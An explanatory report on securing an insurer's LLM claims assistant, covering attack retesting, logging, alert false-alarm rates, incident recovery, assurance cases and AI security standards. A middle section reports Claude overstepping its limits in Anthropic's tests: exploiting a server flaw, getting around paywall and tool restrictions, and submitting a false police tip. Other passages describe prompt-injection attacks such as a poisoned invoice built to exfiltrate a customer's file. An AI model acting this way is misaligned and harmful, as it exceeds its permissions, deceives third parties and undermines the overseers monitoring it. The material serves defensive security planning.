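The same attack does not always work twice on the same model, so testers should run each one several times. Small differences can still be due to chance. Suppose three of 300 attacks succeed against the old version of an insurer's model and nine of 300 succeed against the new one. The success rate has risen by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The insurer could run more attacks before deciding whether to release the new version, or it could delay the release, since the nine successes need investigation in any case.

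Rerunning saved attacks can show that an old weakness has returned, but it cannot find new ones. The human team needs to do another round of testing when the insurer adopts a new model or adds a tool that can change records, but probably not when it rewords one standard letter. The document store changes every hour, which is too often to run a full test after each change, so the insurer has to rely on the daily planted instruction and on monitoring.

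### What to log

To investigate a strange payout, staff need to know what the assistant read, what it tried to do and on whose behalf. The ordinary software around the model should record this, because a manipulated model might leave things out. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to the logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

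| What to record | What it can show | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including the user's question | Where an attack arrived | Customers' letters and employees' questions |
| Identity and version of each retrieved document | Which answers a false document affected | Low, if the log leaves out the text |
| Tool calls, with their values and results | What the assistant changed or sent | Amounts, addresses and medical details |
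| User, agent and credential | Whose authority the assistant used | A detailed record of each employee's work |
| Refusals by the model, policy service or approver | Failed attempts, which may come before a successful one | Low |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Whether a recent change caused the problem | None |

The fraud model's log needs to include the fields of each claim, the score, the model version and the resulting decision. It should also record each broker's portal queries, to help reveal attempts to copy the model.

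A complete log is itself a sensitive data store. Suppose staff use the assistant heavily, with each of the 2,000 employees starting 25 sessions a day, where a session is one request and all the work that follows from it. If an average session contains 30 kilobytes of text, the log grows by

50,000 × 30 KB = 1.5 GB a day

After 90 days, the log would hold 4.5 million sessions, many of them with medical details. A thief who could read the log could get those details without attacking the assistant. Employees may also stop asking useful questions if their managers can read everything they ask.

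The insurer can reduce the loss of privacy by keeping full text for 30 days and the rest of the record for two years. The two-year record would contain document identifiers, tool names, amounts and account names, but no letters or reports. Only a few investigators should have access to the full text, and the system should record each time they open it.

Deleting text early can also make an attack harder to investigate. In the cases of unauthorised access described earlier, Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. An insurer that discovered an attack that late would still have the list of documents and actions, but not the conversation. It can partly avoid this by keeping the full text of any session that caused an alert or a large payment.

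### Too many false alarms

Monitoring software can give each session a suspicion score, but hostile sessions are rare. Suppose five of the 50,000 daily sessions are hostile. The software detects 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will produce

real alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Only about 4.5 of the 505 alerts a day are real (0.9%). Checking all 505 at five minutes each takes 42 hours of staff time. Investigators who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real attack will probably begin closing alerts without reading them, much like users who approve every request from a coding agent.

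Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only half a real alert a day. The false alarms matter far more. In general, if N sessions include h hostile ones, and the software has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

d × h / (d × h + f × (N − h))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 legitimate sessions, for half the alerts to be real.

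A second check can reduce the number of false alerts. Anthropic used two stages when it searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases of unauthorised access. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of an internet connection, and Claude then reviewed those. If the insurer's second check kept 90% of the real alerts and wrongly kept 2% of the false ones, about four real and ten false alerts would remain each day. The two checks would have to make different mistakes, though, and a letter worded to look harmless might get past both.

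### Alerts on forbidden actions

Another way to cut false alarms is to watch for actions that legitimate use should never require. The assistant's redesign makes these easy to define. The part that fills in forms never needs to request a medical report, and the part that acts on claims never needs to search a mailbox. The software already refuses such requests, but with an alert, staff also learn that someone may be testing the system.

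Models sometimes request the wrong tool by mistake. Suppose this happens in one of every 10,000 honest sessions, and three of the five hostile sessions lead to a forbidden request. The insurer then gets about five false alerts and three real ones each day, so about 38% of the alerts are real. Checking all eight takes 40 minutes.

This method misses two of the five hostile sessions, whereas the suspicion score missed one in ten. It would also miss a forged invoice, because paying invoices is a permitted action. The insurer should therefore investigate every forbidden request, use the suspicion scores to choose a sample of other sessions, and watch totals such as the monthly increase in payouts to each garage.

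Monitoring software can respond before a person sees the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer can use fixed rules to reliably catch the actions on its list, along with a classifier that can catch actions nobody thought to include.

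An automatic response should normally stop only the affected session and hold further messages from the same sender. If one forbidden request shut down the whole assistant, anyone who could trigger such a request by email could leave adjusters without the assistant for the day.

### What slow detection cost in Anthropic's tests

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several actions that Claude should not have taken on real websites, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

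In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

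Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and that the police called the delay unacceptable. They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

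Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal, and there is no sign that the tip misled an investigation. But the spam filter prevented that, not Anthropic's monitoring. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent more than two months on a false lead before anyone corrected it. Logging alone did not help, because the record existed from the first day and nobody had noticed it.

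Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic also briefed the White House, notified the agencies and began changing its training.

No attacker was involved in these cases. Anthropic attributes most of them to the model working around an obstacle instead of stopping. The insurer's tests should therefore include ordinary tasks that the assistant cannot complete, such as a claim with a missing document, to see whether it stops and asks for help.

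For the insurer, the cost of a delay grows with every wrong decision. If a fault added €250 to three payouts a day, finding it after one day would cost €750. After 72 days the insurer would have lost

72 × 3 × €250 = €54,000

and would have 216 claims to correct.

### Recovering from an attack

Suppose a garage's invoice enters the document store on Monday morning with a hidden passage that inflates typical repair costs and tries to make the assistant send out a customer's file. On Thursday evening an alert shows a forbidden request. Staff should then take these steps:

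1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled tasks and other agents that it has started. If the server may hold evidence in its memory, staff should cut its network connection and copy the memory before shutting it down.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. An attacker who has copied a key can use it even when the agent is off. Staff should replace every key the agent could read as well as the one in the alert.
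3. Preserve the logs by copying them to storage that the agent's accounts cannot reach, and pause automatic deletion.
4. Restore a clean search index or model. For a document store, staff can return to Sunday's copy and add the later documents back after checking them. A poisoned fraud model needs the rollback described earlier.
5. Trace the affected decisions, correct them and tell the people concerned.

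These steps overlap, so one person can copy the logs while another revokes keys. Nobody should delay stopping an agent that is still sending out data. The insurer should decide beforehand who may switch the assistant off at night without first finding a director. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the whole procedure in advance. A practice run can reveal, for example, that nobody knows how to restore Sunday's index.

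Tracing usually takes the longest. From Monday to Thursday the assistant handled about 200,000 sessions. If the log lists the retrieved documents, a search for the invoice might find 60 sessions, 12 of which came before a payment decision. Staff can review those in an afternoon. Without that list, they would have to review every session, which would take more than 3,300 hours even at one minute each.

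The 12 decisions include those that adjusters made themselves after reading a false answer. The log of the assistant's actions would not show these, so staff have to compare session times with later changes in the claims database. They should also look for copies of the hidden passage in summaries, emails and other documents.

Before restarting the assistant, the insurer adds the garage's invoice to its saved attacks and checks that the repaired system resists it and several variations. The assistant can then return in stages, an approach the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends for first releases. It might only answer adjusters' questions for the first week, then propose changes to claims for a person to approve. It could regain its €250 limit once the checks have found no further problems.

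## Showing that the controls are good enough

The insurer now has access lists, test results and logs, but its directors and customers need to know whether the assistant is secure enough to use. Assurance means giving them evidence and arguments that justify confidence in its security, since most of them cannot inspect the system themselves.

### How an assurance case differs from a checklist

An assurance case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "an outsider cannot make the assistant send claims data outside the company". The evidence is test results, configuration files and other records. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim and what would have to go wrong for the claim to fail.

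A completed checklist shows only that certain controls exist. The insurer's original assistant could have passed a checklist that required a login, encrypted storage, an injection filter and full logs, even though it had 36 paths an attacker could use to steal data. Checklists are still useful for routine jobs that people forget, such as revoking old keys.

An assurance case can become a formality too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious design faults, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. The insurer can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to try to disprove its case.

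### A case for the redesigned assistant

Taken literally, the insurer's claim is false, because claims data leaves the company every day in letters to customers and in prompts to the LLM provider. A more exact version is:

*Someone who can only send the insurer mail, supplier documents or claim attachments cannot make the assistant give claims data to anyone who has no right to it.*

This version leaves out dishonest staff, stolen keys and a break-in at the LLM provider, which need cases of their own.

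The argument is that an attacker needs outside text, private data and an outbound channel in the same run of the model. The redesign keeps them in separate runs, and the form that links those runs is too small to carry an instruction. The table breaks this argument into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run that fills in forms cannot open a private store | Access list; a test program that tried every store and got nothing | Each run starts without text from earlier ones | An engineer may widen access to fix a fault |
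| The run that answers adjusters cannot send anything to an outsider | Network logs from tests; a screen that shows only plain text | The LLM provider keeps prompts confidential | An adjuster may copy an answer into an email |
| The actor gets nothing from outsiders except the form's restricted fields | Code that rejects other values; a comparison of each document's label with its origin | Staff label new documents correctly | One wrong label would let outside text in |
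| The actor can write only to the customer or supplier on the claim | Forbidden requests that the policy service rejected | The contact details are correct | A fraudster may have changed them by phone |
| No other store or channel exists | Inventory search; a network rule that blocks unlisted destinations | Listed services do not forward data | The EchoLeak attack used an approved service that did |

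The case for the controls does not rely on the model ignoring planted instructions, because even if 300 attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% per attempt. That is too high to claim that such attacks cannot succeed.

Tests of the policy service need variety too. If the actor has two outbound tools, four staff roles can use it and there are six kinds of recipient, testers should cover all

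2 × 4 × 6 = 48

combinations.

The limit on recipients is a backup, so the main claim could survive without it, but the other four sub-claims all have to be true. If the insurer puts the chance that each is false at 5%, the chance that all four are true is at least

1 − (4 × 0.05) = 80%

This holds even if the doubts are related, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Suppose instead that the insurer has a 20% doubt about its list of stores and channels and a 1% doubt about each of the others. The result is at least 77%, and more work on the other three could add only three points, so the insurer should spend the time looking for channels it has missed. These percentages are judgements, but they show the directors how much doubt remains about a claim that something "cannot" happen.

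### Who accepts the remaining risk

David C advises telling the people who own the risk that prompt injection will remain possible, whatever product the company buys. At the insurer, the owner could be the head of claims, who benefits from the assistant and has authority to switch it off. The security team can estimate the risk, but it shouldn't accept it on behalf of the department that gets the savings.

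The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that policy state who owns the risks and who is legally accountable. They describe a case in which several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and the scattered logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice was at fault. Naming an owner beforehand settles who has to deal with such an error, even if its cause remains unclear.

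The owner's decision should also reach the directors. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends feeding registers of technology risks into the risk profile of the whole enterprise. The insurer might record in its register that a planted instruction could expose up to 2,000 customers' records, and that the head of claims accepts this risk until 1 June 2027.

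The acceptance should end early if any of these things happens:

- someone adds a source, store, tool or outbound channel
- the form gains a free-text field
- the adjusters' screen starts to load links or images
- two systems begin to share an account
- the LLM provider changes its terms on storing prompts
- a test or incident contradicts a sub-claim

A new version of the model is not on the list, because the case should hold even if the model follows every planted instruction. The insurer would still retest the new version, since it might fill in forms less accurately.

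The acceptance also needs an end date, because attackers can find new methods even when nothing at the insurer has changed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems to AI.

### What the standards and the law require

Of the main documents, EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, comes closest to a full set of security requirements for AI. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on British and American guidelines and on the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes 13 principles covering an AI system from design to end of life, including assessing threats, tracking assets and testing before release.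 ETSI's implementation guide has examples of a customer chatbot and a fraud detection system, which are similar to the insurer's own systems.

ETSI presents its European Standard *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) as support for the EU's AI Act. The standard is not a law, though, and following it probably does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related EU directive or regulation.

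NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) is voluntary and covers AI risks in general. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and lets each company decide how much risk to accept. NIST is revising the framework, which now carries a note that the White House asked for references to misinformation, diversity and climate change to be removed. Removing them would have little effect on a company's case that its controls against data theft are good enough.

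Two more detailed NIST projects are unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It is not meant to replace existing frameworks. The public comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

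The other project concerns control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue. The planned overlays include one for predictive AI, which would suit the fraud model, and one for single agents, which would suit the assistant. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offers a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no full public draft. The new names follow a September 2026 executive order requiring US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order did not change documents NIST had already issued.

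ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, so it is more relevant to the insurer, but a company cannot get a certificate for following it.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not set an acceptable attack success rate. An amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which for most systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the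 new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Published January 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | The company's own assessment |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final since December 2025 | Companies whose contracts require it | An assessment against its provisions, by the company or an outsider |
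| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 of January 2023, under revision | Nobody; voluntary | The company's own records |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | The company's own comparison with the listed outcomes |
| NIST control overlays | In development | Nobody yet | Assessment of each control, once final |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Companies that choose it or whose contracts require it | An audit by a certification body |
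| ISO/IEC 27090 | In draft in 2025; check ISO's catalogue before citing it | Nobody; guidance | No set form of evidence |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In law, but not yet applicable | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation; self-assessment for most stand-alone systems |

The insurer's two systems probably fall outside Article 15, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include handling car claims or detecting insurance fraud. The list does include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, so the article would apply to a model that the insurer used to price health cover.

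The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires insurers to manage and test the security of their technology, whether or not it uses AI. It has applied since January 2025, so an insurer in the EU cannot wait until December 2027 to secure its assistant.

### What each kind of check can find

Suppose the insurer has 40 document folders, and someone has mislabelled one folder of supplier documents as staff writing. The actor can now read text written by outsiders, so one of the sub-claims is false. Some of the usual checks are more likely than others to reveal the mistake.

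In a self-assessment, the team that labelled the folders reports whether the labels are correct. The team knows the system well and can repeat the check every month. But it may miss its own labelling mistakes, so the assessment shows only what the company believes about its controls.

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor checks whether the company has a process for managing AI risks and follows it. The auditor might read the labelling procedure and check five of the 40 folders at random, which gives a 12.5% chance of including the mislabelled one. A certificate is good evidence that somebody is responsible for the labels, but it does not establish that the assistant is secure. Its scope may not include the assistant, so customers should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

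In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break in. They can prove that the path exists by planting text in the mislabelled folder and showing that it reaches the actor. But they may spend the week on email instead and miss the fault, so a clean report shows only that the attacks they tried failed.

An independent technical audit gives outsiders access to the code, settings and logs. They can compare all 40 labels with the documents' origins and look for gaps in the argument. The audit can establish whether most of the sub-claims were true at the time of the audit. It is usually the most expensive of these checks, and the insurer cannot give auditors access to the training data of an LLM that it rents. The company being audited normally pays the auditor, who may hope for more work from it.

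The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. It also warns that small changes in wording can change the results of tests on agents, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a serious objection to a case based on the model's behaviour, but a weaker one to the insurer's case, which mostly concerns permissions and network rules that an auditor can inspect directly.

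### Whether standards reduce incidents

No published study appears to show that companies following these AI standards have fewer incidents. ETSI expects its standard to strengthen protection and lower the cost of compliance, but gives no figures. The standard is only a year old and NIST's overlays are unfinished, so the lack of evidence is not a sign that they fail.

A good study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of uncertified companies have an AI incident each year, and certification halves this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

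7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.025² ≈ 900

companies in each group, and honest reports from all of them.

The closest evidence on whether a certificate helps comes from ordinary cyber security. The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate itself probably explains only part of the difference. Cyber Essentials also covers protections such as firewalls and software updates, but not planted instructions.

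IBM's breach study offers a hint about one control for AI. By its figures, about ten of the 126 organisations with an AI incident had proper access controls, as did about 241 of all 602. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share with an AI incident was

with access controls: 10 / 241 ≈ 4%

without them: 116 / 361 ≈ 32%

Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, and those with access controls may have been better run in other ways. The difference is still large enough to suggest that the insurer should pay for access controls before a certificate.

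### Existing security governance or separate AI certification

The six agencies recommend managing AI security within a company's existing cyber security framework. They reason that AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The Drift and LiteLLM attacks support this view, because the attackers used stolen credentials and did not need to manipulate a model. A separate AI team might have considered both attacks outside its responsibility.

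The argument for separate certification is that general auditors may not know what to look for. An auditor could confirm that the mail connector has a strong password without asking who can write to the assistant's prompt. ETSI (2026) says in its announcement of EN 304 223 that AI presents a challenge that traditional software did not. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for AI agents. A certificate also gives customers something simple to ask for, and may persuade directors to pay for specialists.

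However, a company does not need separate governance for AI just because securing it takes specialist knowledge. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 existing frameworks, so a security team can find many of the relevant controls in the framework it already uses. A link shows only that a control is relevant to a vulnerability, so the insurer still has to test whether the control works.

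The insurer should keep one risk register, one incident team and one process for approving changes, and add AI specialists and AI tests to them. It can seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification if important customers ask for it.

### Deciding whether to deploy

In May 2026 the agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also recommend considering other solutions, including getting rid of low-value processes. For example, a web form with the same three fields as the reader's form would do the reader's job without a language model, for any customer willing to use it.

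David C suggests judging a design by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. In one example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The recruiter can probably tolerate that, since an interviewer will still meet the candidate. The insurer could not tolerate the same weakness in a tool that changes bank details, so it left bank details out of the form.

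Companies can also make a good case for deploying agents more widely. The agencies do not compare agents with the staff they would assist, who also fall for forged invoices and phishing emails. A strict ban may lead employees to use unapproved tools that the company cannot monitor. The danger depends on the design as well as the task, so an assistant that cannot send data out is safer with a sensitive file than one that can. The agencies note in their guidance that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, so they expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

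The case that the controls are good enough is strongest where software limits the damage and staff can reverse mistakes. It is weaker for data theft, because nobody can undo the leak of a medical report once a stranger has read it. In November 2026, almost two years after Microsoft learned of EchoLeak, it was still fixing flaws in Copilot that allowed data theft. A company that uses an agent also gets the savings, while its customers bear much of the harm from a leak.

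The insurer can compare two versions of its assistant. In the full version, the reader and actor together handle 350 of the 500 daily messages, each of which would take an adjuster four minutes. In a limited version there is no actor. The reader fills in the form, an adjuster spends one minute checking it against the message, and ordinary software makes the change. At €40 an hour and 250 working days a year, the savings before running costs are:

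full version: 350 × 4 / 60 × €40 × 250 ≈ €233,000

limited version: 350 × 3 / 60 × €40 × 250 = €175,000

The actor therefore adds about €58,000 a year. If a leak would cost €3 million, the actor is not worth having if it raises the yearly chance of a leak by more than

58,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The assurance case left up to a 20% chance that a sub-claim was false. If attackers had a 10% chance of finding and exploiting such a fault within a year, the risk of a leak that year would be up to about 2%. Some of that risk would remain without the actor, but the estimates are too rough to show that the actor is worth the risk it adds.

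The insurer should therefore start with the limited version and leave medical reports out of the reader's searches. This keeps three-quarters of the savings and brings the insurer much closer to the agencies' advice, although claim files are still sensitive. After six months, the head of claims can use the test results, near misses and actual time savings to decide whether to add the actor with its €250 limit.
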